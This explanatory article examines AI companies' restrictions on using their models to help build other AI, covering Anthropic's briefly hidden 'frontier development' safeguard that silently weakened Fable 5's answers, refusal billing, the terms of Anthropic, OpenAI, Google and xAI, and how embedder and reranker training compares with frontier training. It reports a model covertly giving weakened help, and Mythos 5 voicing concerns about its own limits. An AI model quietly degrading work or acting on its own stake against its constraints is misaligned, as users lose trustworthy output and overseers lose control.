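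Anthropic's own results show how much a restriction can obscure what a benchmark score measures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but in 20.9% of Fable's attempts a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 finished the task. An outside tester could have counted those attempts from the notices. No tester could have counted the attempts affected by the hidden limit, even though some benchmarks include tasks close to the restricted work. FrontierSWE, for example, includes designing new optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training.

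Independent testing was still difficult when the limits were visible. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because of the 30-day retention rule. But with notices, testers could at least say which part of the model they had failed to measure.

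### A precedent for undisclosed changes

Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though not its application to any particular request. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the more troubling case in which a company changes a model while it is running and discloses neither. Such changes are much easier to hide than changes to what a model is trained to do. A company could introduce or withdraw one quickly, and apply it to a single political party or even one person. The essay points out that AI companies have not clearly pledged to avoid making such changes in secret.

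Anthropic did nothing of that kind, and people could object only because it disclosed the measure. The episode did show that a leading company could selectively weaken its model and was willing to do so to paying customers. The backlash may also have had the perverse effect of discouraging other companies from disclosing such measures.

### Anthropic's concerns about the model's welfare

One objection came from inside Anthropic. The company studies whether its models might have interests of their own, and the model welfare assessment in its system card included a section on the hidden limit. Anthropic kept that section when it revised the card, under a heading that refers to the measures as "competitive use safeguards".

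Early prototypes of the safeguard repeatedly caused Mythos 5's reasoning to fail, and the model showed what looked like distress. Anthropic compared this behaviour to "answer thrashing", in which a model goes back and forth between answers without settling. With later prototypes, it monitored the model's visible behaviour and used probes to look for signs of distress in the network's internal activity. With the released version, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard.

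Anthropic also considered whether the limit went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible replacement but still has some concerns about it.

These findings are hard to interpret because nobody knows whether apparent distress in a model involves any experience, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value. Even if models have no welfare, the prototypes show that weakening a model on one subject can disrupt its reasoning in ways its developers did not intend.

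### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, a day after the release. In a statement to *Wired*, it apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Programs that called Fable directly would get a refusal with a reason. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the system card's description of the hidden methods and recorded the change in a changelog.

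Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* but thought it would be much better to drop the whole category. Anthropic instead added a reason for keeping it. A spokesperson said in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that runs them at full potential. The spokesperson said the safeguards were meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising their own chips. This reason applies much more to chip design and low-level software than to an embedder for a travel app.

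The spokesperson also told Goldman that making the restriction visible might mean more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers, and that the company was working to reduce them as fast as possible. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic was for the hidden version, which Anthropic had said it could target more narrowly, so it is probably too low for the visible one. One early user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user added that the work was good enough that they knew of the switch only from the notice.

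Customers had little time to try the new arrangement. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, according to the company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The order was separate from the dispute over hidden limits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customer access on 1 July.

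Some later articles still say that Fable weakens its answers to AI developers without telling them, but Anthropic abandoned that policy the day after publishing it. Others confuse the hidden version with the later one. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, writes that the original policy silently passed requests to a less capable model, although Anthropic had said that Fable would not fall back to another model.

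## What do companies' written rules allow today?

Anthropic describes its limit on frontier LLM development differently in four public documents. The revised system card gives the most general description. It keeps the three examples Anthropic gave for the hidden version: pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Anthropic expects the limit not to affect "the vast majority of AI development or research".

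Anthropic's help page for the Fable models has a different list, described as "a narrow set" of tasks. It still includes distributed training and accelerator design, but omits pretraining pipelines and adds "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* gives only one example, kernel development for certain accelerators. On that page, Anthropic promises little effect on "traditional AI or ML development".

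All three lists only give examples, so a pretraining pipeline may still trigger the limit on Fable even though the help page doesn't mention pretraining. Anthropic also doesn't define a non-standard chip. It probably means an accelerator other than the Nvidia processors that most developers rent, which would fit the reason its spokesperson gave in June, that foreign adversaries should not use Claude to optimise their own chips. A startup that picked an unusual chip because it was cheap would have to send a request to find out whether the limit applies.

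The documentation for programmers uses a different test. Anthropic defines the refusal category "frontier_llm" as covering requests that "could help with the development of competing AI models". Competing models only partly overlap with frontier models. A small company's general-purpose chatbot may compete with Claude without coming near the frontier, so this definition fits it better than the system card's wording does. The system card's wording is the better fit for a national laboratory that pretrains a very large model for its own scientists, since that model may be at the frontier without competing for customers. The four documents don't make clear which of the two the classifier is meant to catch.

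None of the descriptions sets a threshold for compute or model size, and none mentions embedders or rerankers. The most useful word in them for work like Ready's is "traditional". A reranker built on BERT, a 2018 model, is clearly traditional, but one fine-tuned from Llama 3 is less clearly so, even though it does the same job in the finished product.

### Which models have the limit

As of December 2026, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the frontier-development classifier, but Opus 5 does not. Anthropic's programming documentation also lists two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, among those with safety classifiers, but doesn't specify which categories apply to each model.

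If Fable or Opus 5.5 declines a frontier-development request, the request can go to Opus 5. In practice, Anthropic limits its help with this work to what Opus 5 can do rather than refusing outright. Someone who keeps triggering the classifier while training models can choose Opus 5 from the start.

In the apps, a conversation that has switched to Opus stays on Opus until the user changes the model back. Changing back can trigger the classifier again because the flagged request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that request first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they choose to reword it or send it to the weaker model.

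Refusals are easier to miss in software that calls Claude directly through the API. The API returns a refusal as a successful response with a field that gives the reason, so a monitoring system that only counts errors won't register it. A programmer can have the API retry on the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal, or name up to three fallback models. After one fallback, the API usually sends further requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls that an agent's tools make, so if an agent hands a training script to a second agent, its own requests may be answered while the second agent's are refused.

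### What a refusal costs

On launch day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic would not charge for a request it blocked before the model produced any output. Their guide had no category for frontier development because the limit on that work was hidden at the time.

When a refusal arrives before any output, Anthropic now charges for it in three categories: biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and frontier development. It still doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. As of September 2026, Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measures few false positives in the three categories.

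Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens. At that price, an engineer who sends 200,000 tokens of training code and gets a refusal pays $2, or less if the code was already cached. If Opus 5 then answers, the engineer also pays Opus 5's rates, minus a credit for the cost of caching the conversation again. Someone testing what the classifier blocks could send 10,000 requests of 500 tokens each for $50. The charge therefore does little to deter people who probe the classifier with short prompts, while an honest engineer with a large codebase pays far more per refusal.

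In every category, when a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and whatever the model had already written.

### What the contracts prohibit

Customers can breach a company's terms even when no classifier flags their requests. For example, Opus 5 has no classifier for frontier development, but a customer who uses its help to build a rival to Claude still breaches Anthropic's terms.

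Anthropic's commercial terms, which cover businesses and anyone with an API key, prohibit using Claude to build "a competing product or service", including to train competing models. Model training is only one example, because the terms state elsewhere that "including" is not limiting. They don't define "competing", so the ban can widen as the company adds products, without any change to its wording. Anthropic's products now include Claude Design, Claude Science and a version of Claude for Microsoft 365.

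Anthropic must mean the clause more narrowly than it reads, because the same terms allow customers to power their own products with Claude. Taken literally, the clause would cover almost everyone, including Ready's travel agent, which competes with Claude for travellers who would otherwise ask Claude where to go. The closest thing to a definition is Anthropic's separate help page on training models with Claude's outputs, which permits semantic search tools and prohibits general-purpose chatbots.

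A customer that breaches the terms can be suspended and must also defend Anthropic against third-party claims arising from the breach. Anthropic transfers its rights in Claude's outputs to the customer "subject to" compliance with the terms, so a breach could weaken a company's claim to the data it trained on. The terms also prohibit helping someone else compete, so a contractor can't use Claude to write training software for a rival laboratory.

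Individuals who use Claude.ai or Claude Pro are under a different contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit using the services to develop competing products, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". This could mean that training a model is prohibited only when the model competes with Anthropic's services, or that training any model counts as competing. On the second reading, a student who asks Claude Pro for help training a spam filter is in breach.

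The narrow reading is more plausible. The phrase about training depends grammatically on the ban on competing products, and Anthropic tells users of its apps that its classifiers should mostly not affect ordinary machine-learning work. Still, a founder who writes reranker code on a personal Pro subscription has accepted looser wording than one who uses a company API key, so the API key is the safer choice for a business.

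Google's terms for the Gemini API are narrower than Anthropic's commercial terms because they only prohibit using the service to develop competing models, not competing products in general. xAI's enterprise terms are broader because they prohibit using its services to help develop any product that competes with or is similar to one of them.

### OpenAI's exemption for embedders and classifiers

OpenAI's contract deals with search models directly. Customers may not use the output of OpenAI's models to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, except models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data (e.g., embeddings or classifiers)". The exception applies only if the customer doesn't distribute these models or make them commercially available to third parties.

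OpenAI (2023) already had this exception in its business terms of August 2023, and kept the wording in its services agreement of May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that the current standard agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in place on 21 October. A version for US government customers, approved on 30 April 2026, repeats the 2025 wording exactly. The November update of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the agreement where the two conflict, contains no rule on training competing models. The exception is therefore very probably still available to ordinary business customers.

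The clause combines two of the dividing lines introduced earlier. The first is the type of model, since the clause treats systems that sort data more leniently than those that write text. The second is what the company does with the model, which is close to purpose. The clause sets no limit on compute, so a company could train a very large embedder on OpenAI's outputs and stay within the exemption as long as it kept the model to itself.

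OpenAI names embedders and classifiers but not rerankers. Sorting documents is a way of organising data, so a reranker almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear what counts as making a model commercially available. If a shop uses the reranker in its search box, customers receive sorted results, not the model. The natural reading is that the shop has kept the model in-house, though the agreement doesn't address this arrangement. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would be distribution, even if the download were free.

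Losing the exemption doesn't automatically put a company in breach, because the underlying ban covers only models that compete with OpenAI. But an embedder that a startup sells to other developers competes directly with the embedding models OpenAI sells. It is less clear whether a reranker for sale competes. It does if "products and services" includes the search features inside OpenAI's own tools, but it may not if the phrase covers only things OpenAI sells separately.

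### Coding help, training data and distillation

A developer can use an LLM to help train another model in two ways. The LLM can help with the engineering, such as writing the training loop or finding a memory leak. It can also produce the new model's training data, such as answers to imitate or labels to predict. This second use is distillation in the broad sense, even if the new model is tiny and only returns scores.

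The contracts mostly cover both AI-generated data labels and AI-written training code. Anthropic's commercial terms ban accessing its services to build a competitor. OpenAI's ban applies to output, which its agreement defines as whatever the services return in response to an input. That includes training scripts as well as relevance labels. A company that pays people to label its data is still bound by OpenAI's rule if an OpenAI model wrote the training code.

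Anthropic's classifiers separate the two more sharply. The frontier-development classifier targets engineering help, while another, under the category name "reasoning_extraction", targets distillation, specifically copying the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it had identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries. It has since dropped the fallback for this category and now blocks requests for the model's reasoning outright on the Fable models and on Opus 5 and 5.5.

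Reasoning is more worth protecting than labels because a new model can learn much more from it. A relevance score from 0 to 3 carries at most two bits, so 100,000 scores carry at most 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. That is enough to tune a reranker but far too little to reproduce Claude's general ability. Worked reasoning on 100,000 hard problems, by contrast, would show a rival model how to approach them step by step.

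No company discussed here prohibits distillation as a technique. OpenAI allows it for in-house embedders and classifiers, and for customising its own models through its fine-tuning service. Anthropic permits it for semantic search. The companies object when the new model is a competitor, or when the distillation is what OpenAI calls "model extraction or stealing attacks", which its agreement prohibits as reverse engineering.

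The reasoning classifier can nevertheless flag a harmless labelling job. Engineers who have an LLM grade search results often ask for a short structured reply with one field for the reasoning and another for the score, partly because an explanation makes odd grades easier to check. Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in structured output among the common causes of a refusal in this category. It recommends asking instead for a brief explanation or for the evidence behind the result.

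The mistake can be expensive. Suppose a startup sends 100,000 pairs of queries and documents at 600 tokens each, and the classifier refuses all of them before any output. At Fable 5's launch price, before any discount, the startup would pay $600 for 60 million input tokens and get no labels. If it submitted the job as a batch, each refused item would come back marked "succeeded", with the refusal recorded in a separate field. Testing the prompt on a few pairs first would cost almost nothing.

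### One reranker under every rule

Suppose a startup has a commercial account with one of these companies. It uses an LLM to write its training code and to grade 100,000 pairs of queries and documents, trains a reranker on the grades, and uses the reranker in its own search. A year later, other companies ask to buy the reranker. The table also includes Anthropic's consumer terms, in case a founder did the work on a personal subscription.

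| Rule | Used in the startup's own search | Sold to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: frontier-development classifier | Probably no effect, though no wording covers rerankers | Same; the wording doesn't mention sales |
| Anthropic: reasoning classifier | No effect if the prompt asks for scores or brief explanations | Same |
| Anthropic: commercial terms | Allowed, as a semantic search tool | Probably allowed; "competing" is undefined |
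| Anthropic: consumer terms | Coding help unclear; automated collection of labels prohibited | Same |
| OpenAI: services agreement | Allowed under the exemption | Exemption lost; prohibited if the reranker competes with OpenAI |
| Google: Gemini API terms | Allowed unless the reranker competes with the service | Same test, with no answer for rerankers |

In-house use is safe almost everywhere. The one firm prohibition is in the consumer terms, which forbid automated access except through an API key or with Anthropic's explicit permission. Using a script to collect 100,000 grades through a personal Claude.ai account would therefore break the rules, whatever the startup did with the reranker.

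The contracts differ on selling the reranker. The best evidence that Anthropic allows it is the help page that permits semantic search tools, since a reranker is a component of such a tool and a buyer would use it to build one. But the commercial terms are the contract, and they don't contain that permission. A startup that planned to make most of its revenue from the reranker would have good reason to ask Anthropic for the express approval that the terms provide for.

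OpenAI's agreement allowed the startup to train the reranker on the labels because the startup had no plans to distribute the model. The exemption covers only models that aren't distributed, so it ends with the first sale, even though the weights haven't changed. If the reranker competes with an OpenAI product, the startup would then have to get OpenAI's permission or train a replacement without OpenAI's output, which would mean replacing the training code as well as the labels. The agreement doesn't address what happens if another company buys the whole startup, including the reranker.

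Neither contract exempts small models or small sellers. A two-person company that sells its reranker to a single customer has to answer the same question about competition as a large AI laboratory, with less legal help.

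## How much does training an embedder or reranker share with training a frontier model?

Anthropic's published examples of restricted work are parts of a training pipeline, such as distributed training and kernel development, rather than kinds of model. Engineers who train embedders and rerankers work on several of the same parts. They usually start from an LLM, often split the job across processors, and use much of the same software as a frontier laboratory. But they rarely pretrain the LLM themselves, and their training takes tens of thousands to tens of millions of times less computation than training a frontier model.

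### How an embedder learns

An embedder learns from pairs of a query and a document that answers it. For a travel app, one pair might be "fishing village, not touristy" and the description of a quiet harbour. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring the two texts' vectors closer together. If training did only this, the model could succeed by giving every text the same vector. Developers therefore add negatives, documents that don't answer the query, and training pushes their vectors away from the query's.

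Most recent recipes use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE:

L = −log( exp(s₊/t) / Σ exp(sᵢ/t) )

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the query and the right document, the sum runs over the right document and all the negatives, and t is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability the model gives the right document among the candidates.

Suppose the right document scores 0.8, two negatives score 0.5 and 0.3, and t is 0.1. The exponentials are exp(8) ≈ 2,981, exp(5) ≈ 148 and exp(3) ≈ 20. The probability is 2,981/3,149 ≈ 0.9465, and the loss is about 0.055, so the model has little left to learn from this example. If the closer negative scored 0.75 instead of 0.5, the probability would fall to 0.62 and the loss would rise to 0.48, almost nine times as high.

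For this reason, developers look for hard negatives, which are documents that resemble an answer but don't answer the query. For the harbour query, a ski resort is an easy negative and a famous fishing village full of day-trippers is a hard one. The temperature controls how much the hard negatives dominate the loss. *Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) uses a temperature of 0.02. At that setting, the original example would have a loss below one millionth, and only a negative that scored nearly as high as the right document would matter.

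To find hard negatives, a developer can run an existing embedder over the document collection and take the highest-ranked documents that nobody has labelled as right. Some of these will be right answers that the labellers missed, and training on them as negatives teaches the model a mistake. Nvidia's recipe in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) discards any candidate that scores at least 95% as high as the known answer, so if the known answer scores 0.8, the cut-off is 0.76. A developer can also ask an LLM to write hard negatives, but *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found that the artificial texts have quirks that the embedder can learn to recognise instead of learning relevance.

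The negatives that take the least computation come from the batch, the set of examples the model processes before each weight update. In a batch of 512 pairs, each query can use the other 511 documents as negatives, since the model has to compute their vectors anyway.

In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) published a recipe that several later projects build on. They started from Qwen3, a family of open-weight LLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained embedders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote most of the training data. Given documents from Qwen3's pretraining corpus, it chose a kind of reader who might want each one and wrote a query from that reader's point of view.

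This produced about 150 million pairs for a first round of training. The second round used about 12 million of the better synthetic pairs and 7 million pairs from labelled datasets. The team then merged several snapshots of the model by interpolating between their weights. On a multilingual benchmark of 131 tasks, the largest embedder scored 70.6, against 68.4 for Google's Gemini Embedding, and the smallest scored 64.3. The smallest would have scored 61.2 without the synthetic data and 62.6 without merging.

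Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the recipe to images and video in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*. Their embedders serve the same purpose as CLIP, the image-and-text model that Ready fine-tunes, but have a much more capable backbone. They trained only a small set of LoRA weights. In the last training stage, they trained the embedder to reproduce a reranker's scores. This made the 2-billion-parameter version better at search but worse at classification, and its overall score fell from 72.1 to 71.5. Merging the versions from before and after that stage raised the overall score to 73.2.

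### How a reranker learns

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the older reranker design, in which the network computes a vector h from the joined query and document, and a small extra layer converts h into a relevance score, s = W·h + b. Many newer rerankers instead use an LLM. Its prompt contains the query, the document, and a yes-or-no question about whether the document meets the requirements.

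Before an LLM produces a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The reranker uses the logits for "yes" and "no", so the model doesn't need to write anything. The relevance score is 1 / (1 + exp(−(yes − no))). If the logit is 2 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the score is about 0.95.

The training loss is −log p(correct word). In this example it is about 0.05 if the document is relevant and about 3.05 if it isn't. Developers use the same loss to pretrain LLMs, but here it applies to a single token, so a program that fine-tunes a chatbot can train a reranker with little change beyond the data. Embedders differ more from LLMs, because their developers typically remove the part of the network that predicts tokens. Their contrastive loss still has the same form as the pretraining loss, except that the model chooses a document from the candidates the developer supplies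 instead of a token from a fixed vocabulary, which has 151,669 entries in Qwen3 models.

Search researchers often measure rerankers by nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten results and reaches 100 for a perfect order. Zhang and colleagues used rerankers to reorder the 100 best matches from their smallest embedder. On English search tasks, the embedder's order scored 61.8, the smallest reranker raised this to 65.8 and the largest to 69.0. On code search, the smallest reranker lowered the score from 75.4 to 73.4, while the largest raised it to 81.2. A startup that trains a small reranker therefore can't assume it will improve on the embedder's order.

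Rerankers also need labels, and LLMs now write many of them. In *ResRank* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max grades passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). *PIXELRAG* (2026), which searches screenshots of web pages, trains its embedder only on labels that an LLM wrote and checked. Whether this is allowed depends on the LLM provider's terms and on what the developer does with the finished model.

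Yes-or-no labels treat a near miss and a hopeless match alike. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with distillation. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, assembled 2.75 million groups of one relevant document and three irrelevant ones of different difficulty, then used Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter reranker as a teacher to score all four. They trained the new model on the ordinary labels and added a penalty whenever it separated two documents' scores by less than the teacher did.

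The penalty for a pair is max(0, m − u), where u is the new model's score gap and m is the teacher's, capped at 4. If the teacher scores three documents 2, −1 and −4, the new model has to separate neighbours by at least 3 and the outer two by at least 4, and wider gaps add no penalty. The smallest model averaged 69.2 with labels alone and 70.4 with the penalty, but 63.9 when the team made it match the teacher's gaps exactly instead of allowing wider ones. It put the three irrelevant documents in the teacher's order in 36.4% of test groups with labels alone and 69.7% with the penalty. The finished 4-billion-parameter reranker averaged 73.6, compared with 72.7 for its teacher, which had twice as many parameters.

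Some recent rerankers add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. *ConFit v3* (2026), a system that matches résumés to jobs, compares two versions. In one, called Rank-R1, the LLM picks the best passage from a set and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the other, ReaRank, the LLM puts the whole set in order and earns

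R = (nDCG_new − nDCG_old) / (nDCG_max − nDCG_old).

When the only relevant document is at rank r, nDCG (on a scale from 0 to 1) is 1/log₂(r + 1). Moving that document from third place to second raises nDCG from 0.50 to 0.63 and earns a reward of 0.26, while moving it from third to first earns a reward of 1. *ConFit v3* describes Rank-R1's signal as weaker because it covers only the top choice. Neither the Qwen3 nor the Tencent rerankers used reinforcement learning, so a developer can build a strong reranker without it.

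### How routine this training has become

*Yalda-Embedding* (2026) shows that training a competitive embedder now takes few resources. To improve Persian search, Taheri, Heydari and Rasooli, from three universities in Iran, collected 1,035,981 pairs from 13 existing sources. They tuned Alibaba's smallest embedder on these pairs in a single pass, using eight of Google's TPU chips. A training run took about five hours, and all the experiments together took about 60. The average score on eight Persian search tasks rose from 0.471 to 0.549, close to the 0.556 of an Alibaba embedder almost seven times as large.

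Most of that gain came from distilling an 8-billion-parameter embedder, as contrastive training alone reached only 0.481. Kolodin and colleagues gained much less, about 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 100, when they distilled a larger model into one with 480 million parameters. Their training already included seven hard negatives for each query. The Persian project had none, so the teacher's graded scores probably gave it information it would otherwise have lacked.

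Tuning a larger backbone can also be quick. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) turns three LLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters into embedders in 800 to 1,000 updates each. Companies also have many open-weight rerankers they could download and adapt. Xu and colleagues compared theirs with 13 others from six families.

In one task of *AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent receives more than 818,000 pairs of queries and right answers and has to prepare the training data for an embedder, including the hard negatives. The training program stays fixed, which is good evidence that the program has become standard and that the skill now lies in the data. But the benchmark's stated purpose is to accelerate automated AI research, so the same job can be routine product work for one team and a research problem for another.

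Most of these papers come from universities and large technology companies, so they are weak evidence of what small product teams do. But they show that the methods are public, the starting models are free, and a useful training run can finish in an afternoon.

### The two pipelines, part by part

Qwen3 is a convenient comparison because Alibaba has described both its pretraining and the embedders and rerankers built on it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers eight LLMs, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The largest is no longer at the frontier, but its pipeline has the same main stages as a frontier model's.

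| Part | LLM pipeline | Embedder or reranker | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Random weights, then trillions of tokens of pretraining | An existing LLM or embedder | Pretraining usually absent |
| Data filtering | Quality, subject and safety labels for trillions of tokens | Scoring, deduplication and balancing of up to millions of pairs | Differs mainly in scale |
| Synthetic data | Trillions of tokens of textbooks, code and other text | Up to about 150 million pairs | Differs in scale and content |
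| Distributed training | Thousands of chips | Often 8 to 64 chips | Same basic technique; problems of extreme scale absent |
| Large batches | Steadier updates and work for many chips | The same, plus more negatives | Partly different purpose |
| Kernels | Existing ones, plus new ones for the laboratory's own needs | Existing ones | Identical where both use existing ones; new ones usually absent |
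| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for mathematics, code and general tasks | Rewards for ordering documents, in some rerankers | Same method, different reward |
| Evaluation | Knowledge, reasoning, coding and dangerous abilities | Search quality, speed and storage | Same procedure, different tests |

The largest difference is in the backbone, the pretrained model that an embedder or reranker is built on. A developer who downloads one skips both the pretraining and the preparation for it. For Qwen3, Alibaba had to extract text from PDFs, design the data mixture and predict good training settings from many smaller experiments. It then trained all the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in three stages. The first used more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, the second about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code and reasoning, and the last hundreds of billions of tokens of long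 documents.

Training an embedder or reranker shares more data work with training a frontier model than one might expect. Alibaba labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field and safety, then used small trial models to choose the data mixture. Tencent's team did similar work on a much smaller scale for its reranker. It kept a synthetic pair only if the teacher judged the document relevant, treated queries with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 as duplicates, and set quotas so that short encyclopedia passages didn't crowd out long legal or technical documents.

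The two pipelines can also share raw data. Tencent took some of its data from FineWeb2, a collection of web text processed for pretraining LLMs, and Alibaba drew the documents for its synthetic pairs from Qwen3's pretraining corpus. An engineer who asks an assistant to clean a pretraining dataset may therefore be building a reranker.

Distributed training overlaps too, because training even a small model can take up much of a chip's memory. During training, the Persian project stored four numbers for each of its model's 596 million weights: the weight itself, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and two running averages. At four bytes per number, this comes to 9.5 gigabytes, and each chip had 16. The project divided these numbers among the eight chips, about 1.2 gigabytes on each, which left room for a large batch. LLM developers also use this technique, called fully sharded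 data parallelism.

With the same settings, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter model would need about 3.8 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 235 such chips before processing any text. Engineers training on thousands of chips also have to handle hardware failures and keep the connections between chips from becoming a bottleneck. Both problems are minor in a five-hour job on eight chips. The code that divides a small model therefore solves an easier problem, even though it may look much like part of a frontier system.

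Large batches can be harder to handle when training a search model than when training an LLM. In ordinary LLM pretraining, the loss on one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch, so an engineer who is short of memory can process the batch in pieces, add up the gradients and get the same update. In contrastive training, each document also serves as a negative for the other queries in the batch. Cutting a batch of 512 into eight pieces leaves each query with 63 negatives instead of 511, unless the engineer writes extra code to share vectors between the pieces. Kolodin's team used batches of 16,384 in its first stage. Helping with such a job involves work on communication between processors, even though the finished model only compares texts.

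Training an embedder or reranker often uses the same kernels as training a frontier model. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training* used FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of the attention calculation that LLM developers also use, along with lower-precision arithmetic and a method that saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. These are settings in existing software, and few search teams would have reason to write a new kernel.

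Embedders have also adopted architecture from large LLMs. Kolodin's largest embedder has 10 billion parameters but uses only about 1.8 billion of them for each token, because each layer sends the token to a few specialised blocks. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model also uses this design, called a mixture of experts. The embedder runs on vLLM, a program that also serves LLMs, and processed 25% more text per second than the team's ordinary 3-billion-parameter model.

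The pipelines differ more clearly in evaluation. Alibaba tested its pretrained LLMs on general knowledge, mathematics, science and code, while a search team measures whether the right document ranks near the top. Both kinds of developer test snapshots on held-out material, and they may use similar programs to run the tests. An engineer who asks for help with nDCG scores, which measure ranking quality, reveals a good deal about the product, but one who asks why the loss jumped after 2,000 updates reveals almost nothing about it.

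The finished models also differ in how much they have changed from their backbones. An embedder without its token-predicting part can't write text, but a yes-or-no reranker keeps that part and is still structurally an LLM, even if it is only useful for search. Only its training and the surrounding software restrict it to two words.

### How much computation each one takes

A common estimate of training compute is

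C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. LoRA needs nearer four in total, because it doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the parameters that each token uses.

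Tuning a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × (6 × 10^8) × 10^9 = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Nearly 28 million such runs would fit into the 10^26 FLOP of a frontier-scale run. The Persian embedder is a real project of about this size. Each of its training texts was cut to at most 512 tokens, so a million pairs come to at most 1.06 billion tokens. The table applies the formula to that project and several others. The figures marked "at most" assume that every text had the maximum length, so the real totals are lower.

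| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Runs that fit into 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian embedder, tuning | 0.6 billion | at most 1.06 billion | at most 3.8 × 10^18 | at least 26 million |
| Tencent's smallest reranker, tuning | 0.6 billion | at most 45 billion | at most 1.6 × 10^20 | at least 600,000 |
| Tencent's largest reranker, tuning | 8 billion | at most 45 billion | at most 2.2 × 10^21 | at least 46,000 |
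| Qwen3-0.6B, pretraining | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | about 770 |
| Largest Qwen3 model, pretraining | 22 billion per token | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | about 21 |

Tencent's runs used 64 Nvidia H20 processors, far more than a self-funded travel app would use, but their total compute was still tens of thousands of times below 10^26 operations. If only the compute from the engineer's own training counts, ordinary search models use far less than frontier models.

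The total is much larger if it includes the backbone's pretraining. Pretraining Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 36,000 times as much as tuning it on 1 billion tokens, so almost all the computation behind such an embedder happened before its developer downloaded the model. The total is still only about 1/770 of 10^26 FLOP, but it depends mostly on the choice of backbone. If a startup switched to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the total would rise to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, even though its engineers would do much the same work.

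It is reasonable to count this inherited compute, since a short tuning run is enough only because the backbone has already learned so much about language. But the amount of pretraining poorly predicts how good the embedder will be. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) compares English models with about 0.5 billion parameters, pretrained on anywhere from 10 billion to about 18 trillion tokens. After the same kind of embedding training, their scores on judging whether sentences have similar meanings rose only from 0.84 to 0.88 as pretraining increased. The models also differed in other ways, and search may benefit more from pretraining than sentence comparison does. Still, adding the backbone's full total would greatly overstate what this embedding task gained from it. Any law that counts training compute must specify whether a fine-tuned model inherits its backbone's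 total.

Distilling from a teacher model adds computation that the formula also leaves out. The Persian project first had to run its 8-billion-parameter teacher over every query and document. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the teacher processed the same tokens as the new embedder, this step took about four times as much computation as training the embedder.

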